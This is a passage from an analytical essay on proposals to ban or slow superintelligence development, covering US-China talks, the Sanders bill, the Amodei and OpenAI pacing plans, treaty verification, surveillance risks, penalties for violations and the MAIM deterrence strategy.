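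Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He also thinks Trump feels freer to talk because Trump believes the United States is ahead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested that September's modest results may be close to the most that current US-China relations allow, VOA reported. The Cold War offers some hope, but progress then was slow. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and agreed to inspections of each other's missile sites in the INF treaty of 1987. At that pace, a channel agreed in 2026 would lead to data centre inspections in 2050.

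American politics could change sooner. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Sanders plans to revive his bill when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. The bill also calls for international agreements to stop others from building superintelligence (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, 2026). But many Democrats may not support a measure from the party's progressive wing, and Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, and a treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate.

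### A ban, a brake, or neither

Supporters of a prohibition want different versions of it. Sanders and Casar want a permanent ban, while MIRI wants a very long pause. ControlAI wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then lead a group of countries that would deter everyone else. Miotti counts more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers who have called for binding limits. A few people inside the industry support the Sanders bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Scholz thinks the current path will most likely end in catastrophe for humanity.

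A larger group wants governments to be able to slow AI down without committing now to do so. It includes the more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies who signed the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, and the Institute for Progress. People who disagree about the danger can support this aim because they don't have to agree on whether to slow AI down. Supporters of a ban can reply that governments may never use the ability.

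Dario Amodei goes further than the letter but rejects a ban. In September, he argued that AI progress should slow enough for safety work to keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and independent testers would examine the model. The government could block unsafe models, and evaluators inside the companies would have much the same access as employees. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable. After finishing a powerful model, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one.

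Amodei still considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). He thinks people can build advanced AI safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The company has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which gives the proposal some credibility, but nobody outside the company can require it to extend the delay.

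OpenAI published its own plan on the same day. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people, and would raise those limits as safeguards improved, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They suggested assessing models partly by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. An inspector could calculate perplexity quite easily, but a model that predicts text well isn't necessarily dangerous, and two models with the same score may differ greatly in what they can do. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that he found it hard to imagine people controlling a system a thousand times smarter than they are.

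OpenAI argued for common rules partly because its pause in September had been costly while its rivals carried on. Companies therefore face much the same dilemma as countries A and B, except that a government can solve it for them by passing a law. The companies disagree about which law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Safety campaigners distrust the proposals for a different reason. In October, they objected to a leaked draft bill from Anthropic because they thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic promised to revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

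Opponents of both a ban and a compulsory slowdown, including the Trump administration, see the danger as manageable and the harm from falling behind China as much more certain. They prefer voluntary commitments, which a company can adjust quickly as the technology changes. Several leaders of AI companies now consider such commitments insufficient.

Polls show that most Americans favour regulating AI, but don't establish which kind of regulation they want. Sanders wrote in The Atlantic that 91 percent of Americans want safeguards on AI and 73 percent fear that it could threaten human survival. Інше ТВ's *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026), a Ukrainian account of his article, gives these figures without naming a pollster. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults and found that 64 percent wanted superhuman AI either never developed or not developed until developers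 had proved it safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, so its choice of questions deserves some caution. None of these polls shows whether Americans would accept Chinese inspectors in Texas. Landes notes that voters approved about 33 local measures restricting data centres in November, mainly because of electricity bills and noise.

### The other side will cheat

Almost every arms control agreement faces the objection that inspectors will miss some violations. Paul Nitze, an American negotiator in the 1980s, answered that they only need to find violations big enough to matter, early enough for the other side to deny the violator any benefit. A few hidden missiles made little difference when each superpower had thousands.

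Nitze's standard suits superintelligence less well, because one successful secret project might matter more than everything the inspectors had prevented. A strict ban would probably make cheating slower and riskier but not impossible, since inspectors might miss a cluster of a thousand chips.

Supporters also reply that without an agreement, a rival doesn't need to cheat, because it can openly train the largest model it can afford. A ban that forced it to use a thousand hidden chips instead of a million declared ones would still reduce the danger, as long as the ban didn't make honest countries less vigilant. The objection is strongest against a treaty that leaves its members unprepared to respond to cheating.

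### The leader gives up its lead

The United States would give up more than China if both stopped, because it is ahead. MIRI concedes this but replies that a lead is worth little if the winner can't control what it builds.

Amodei hopes to keep the lead and use part of it for safety. According to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), he wants Congress to pass three bills that would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and to block China's remote access to data centres. American companies could then slow down without China catching up. If the lead is six months, as MIRI's 2025 estimate suggests, one waiting period of 60 to 90 days would use up a third to half of it. A second could use up most of the rest, unless the export controls slowed Chinese companies by about as much.

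The plan doesn't need China's consent, so it is easier to start than a treaty, but it may also make a treaty harder to reach. China has little reason to open its laboratories to a government that is trying to keep it permanently behind, and every new restriction encourages it to make its own chips. Bessent said that Chinese firms were ordering few of the H200 chips they could still buy because China was trying to build its own supply, though he thought it was many years behind. If China built a chip industry outside American control, Washington would lose one of its strongest means of enforcing a ban.

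### Inspectors may learn too much

Some large data centres serve armies and intelligence agencies. An inspector who examined their work might learn which messages a country can decrypt or how it chooses targets, so governments would want to exempt them. The exempt data centres would then be an obvious place to hide a superintelligence project.

The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar problem through managed access. During a challenge inspection, the host may cover sensitive equipment, remove papers and log off its computers, but must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying with the treaty. This works fairly well for chemicals, because an inspector can take a sample from a pipe without reading anyone's files. It is harder to apply at a data centre, where the inspector needs to examine the computers themselves.

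The United States and China could accept cruder safeguards at military sites, such as power meters and slow connections between groups of chips. These would give each side less assurance than reading the code would, but a cap on the number of chips at those sites would reduce what either side could hide there.

Commercial secrets are an added problem between rival countries, because a stolen training method would also help the thief win a race if the agreement collapsed. Amodei wants companies to protect their model weights and algorithmic secrets from China, while MIRI's draft would have a Chinese inspector read an American company's training code before a medium-sized run. These aims are hard to reconcile unless a trusted computer reads the code instead, and nobody has yet built one that both governments would accept.

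### Monitoring may serve repression

A system for finding secret AI projects would also give governments new powers over people. It might record where researchers work, what they ask AI systems and who rents computing power. A government could use the same records to identify the friends of a dissident physicist or the customers of an opposition newspaper.

Democracies have misused such powers too. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans who were not suspected of anything. The agency relied on a law that Congress passed in 2001 for terrorism and spying investigations. In 2015, a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the collection. A secret court had approved the programme for years, so judicial oversight alone is not much of a safeguard if only the government's lawyers appear before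 the judge.

The methods differ a lot in how much they reveal about people and how many people they affect. A chip register mostly contains serial numbers and addresses of data centres, and a power meter doesn't reveal what anyone has typed. Interviews and employment records affect perhaps tens of thousands of specialists. Screening requests to AI systems could affect hundreds of millions of users, including people asking about their health or marriage. A government worried about repression could therefore begin with hardware and use the more personal methods only where it had specific evidence. It could also forbid using the data in unrelated prosecutions, let an outside body search the logs for abuse, and make the powers expire unless the legislature renewed them.

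Such rules would offer little protection where courts and legislatures don't restrain the government. A treaty might give an authoritarian state a respectable reason to track its scientists and stop them from leaving. MIRI's proposed duty to grant whistleblowers asylum would help those who escape. Supporters of a ban also point out that a superintelligence under one government's control would be a far more powerful tool of repression than any register of chips. That is a good reason to fear superintelligence, but scientists would still be at risk if their government misused the register.

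### People would lose the benefits

Amodei began as a biologist hoping to find better treatments for diseases, including some that had affected his family, and he expects AI to speed up that work enormously. Sanders also accepts that AI is useful in science and health care. They disagree partly about how much of the benefit requires systems that surpass people at nearly everything. MIRI's draft would let people keep using existing models and allow specialised medical ones, so it would sacrifice less of the benefit than turning off all AI. The loss would still be large if only a superintelligence could cure a disease such as Alzheimer's.

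A simple calculation shows what the argument depends on. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that a safe superintelligence would prevent every one of those deaths from the day it started work, which is about as optimistic as anyone can be. Delaying it by a year would then cost 60 million lives, or 0.75 percent of the world's eight billion people:

- 60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.0075

If the year's delay reduced the risk of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, it would save more of the people alive today than would die because of it. Someone who puts the risk at 20 percent and thinks safety research can reduce it by a tenth each year would accept the delay, because the risk would fall by 2 points in the first year. If the risk were 1 percent, the same research would reduce it by only 0.1 points, too little to justify the delay. The calculation leaves out future generations,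 an omission that favours building sooner, and it assumes that the delay makes people safer. If nobody did useful safety research during the pause, or if a less careful developer took the lead, the delay would cause deaths without preventing any.

### What would follow a violation

Fines and prison sentences may deter a company, but other governments need different penalties for a state that breaks a treaty. The table roughly compares four of these penalties.

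| Response | How soon it could stop a project | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No more chips | Probably years | The project keeps the chips it has |
| Economic sanctions | Months or years, if at all | They also hurt the countries that impose them |
| Sabotage | Hours to months | The project can often repair the damage |
| Military attack | Hours or days | It may start a war |

Stopping chip deliveries is the least violent response and the one most directly related to the violation. It would work slowly, because a secret project with 100,000 H100s could reach even the loosest proposed ceiling long before many of its chips wore out. The threat is also weaker against a country that already can't buy the best chips, so the United States would have to let China have some before it could use cutting them off as a penalty under a treaty.

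Sanctions face a similar difficulty. The United States and China already use trade restrictions in ordinary disputes, and their current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Each can hurt the other badly, the United States through chips and China through rare earths and other minerals. Smaller countries would be much easier to punish. A useful provision in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran restored UN sanctions automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no friendly government could protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025.

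MIRI's draft would normally require members to try measures such as trade restrictions, sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council before using sabotage or force. If there was credible evidence that someone was about to build a superintelligence and nothing else had worked, a member could sabotage the project, seize its chips or, as a last resort, destroy its hardware by military force. Any attack would have to be proportionate and aimed only at stopping the project. The other members would promise not to treat it as aggression, and the rules would apply to projects in non-member countries too.

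This promise would be hard to keep. If Chinese missiles hit a data centre in Texas, an American president could hardly tell the public that the attack was lawful under the treaty and required no response. A non-member would not have made the promise. The UN Charter allows force only with the Security Council's approval or in self-defence against an armed attack, and many governments would deny that training a model is an armed attack.

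Past attacks on weapons programmes have also had mixed results. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009, but Iran soon replaced them. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and some historians think the attack pushed Saddam Hussein into the much larger secret programme that inspectors found ten years later. After an attack, an AI project might likewise spread its chips among smaller, better hidden sites.

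### Deterrence without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who later joined Meta, proposed relying on the threat of sabotage. They argue that no great power would let a rival take sole control of superintelligence, because that rival might then dominate everyone else. The threatened state would spy on the rival's project and quietly damage its training runs. If that failed, it could launch a cyberattack on the project's power supply or bomb the data centre. Since each side knows this, neither should risk racing to build superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

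The main attraction of the strategy Hendrycks and his coauthors propose is that it doesn't require a treaty. The United States and China need not agree on a definition, let inspectors into their laboratories or trust an international body. Governments already have spies and hackers, and large data centres are difficult to protect. The strategy has some role for inspection, but depends on it much less than MIRI's draft does. It also allows AI development to continue as long as nobody appears to be trying to dominate the others, so people would keep more of the benefits.

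The threat of sabotage still depends on good intelligence, because a government can't sabotage a project it hasn't found. A small team using a thousand chips to run AI researchers would be as hard to find as it would be under a treaty. The threat therefore works best against huge, visible projects, which are also the ones inspectors could monitor most easily.

It is also unclear when an attack becomes justified. A treaty can set a limit in advance, such as 10^24 FLOP, and a government accused of exceeding it can show its records. Under MAIM, each government decides for itself when a rival's progress has become intolerable. China might see a data centre full of automated AI researchers as a bid for domination, while its American owner saw it as a faster way to write software. Hendrycks and his coauthors want governments to tell each other in advance how they would escalate. This would reduce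 such misunderstandings but require some of the diplomacy the strategy was supposed to avoid.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than the name suggests. A country with nuclear-armed submarines can retaliate after an attack, so it doesn't have to act on an uncertain warning. A country that fears a rival's superintelligence must attack before the system is finished, because afterwards may be too late. This gives it a reason to act early on doubtful evidence. Supporters can answer that this pressure exists with or without a written strategy, and that explaining it openly may discourage countries from racing.

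Both approaches could therefore provoke a war, and much of the danger would come from false alarms. If the chance of a false alarm serious enough to prompt an attack were 5 percent each year, the chance of at least one in twenty years would be about 64 percent. Under a treaty, inspectors could check an alarm before anyone acted on it, provided the suspected government let them in. Under MAIM, that government might have to open its data centre voluntarily during a crisis. Hendrycks and his coauthors suggest building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, but this may also make a government more willing to order one.
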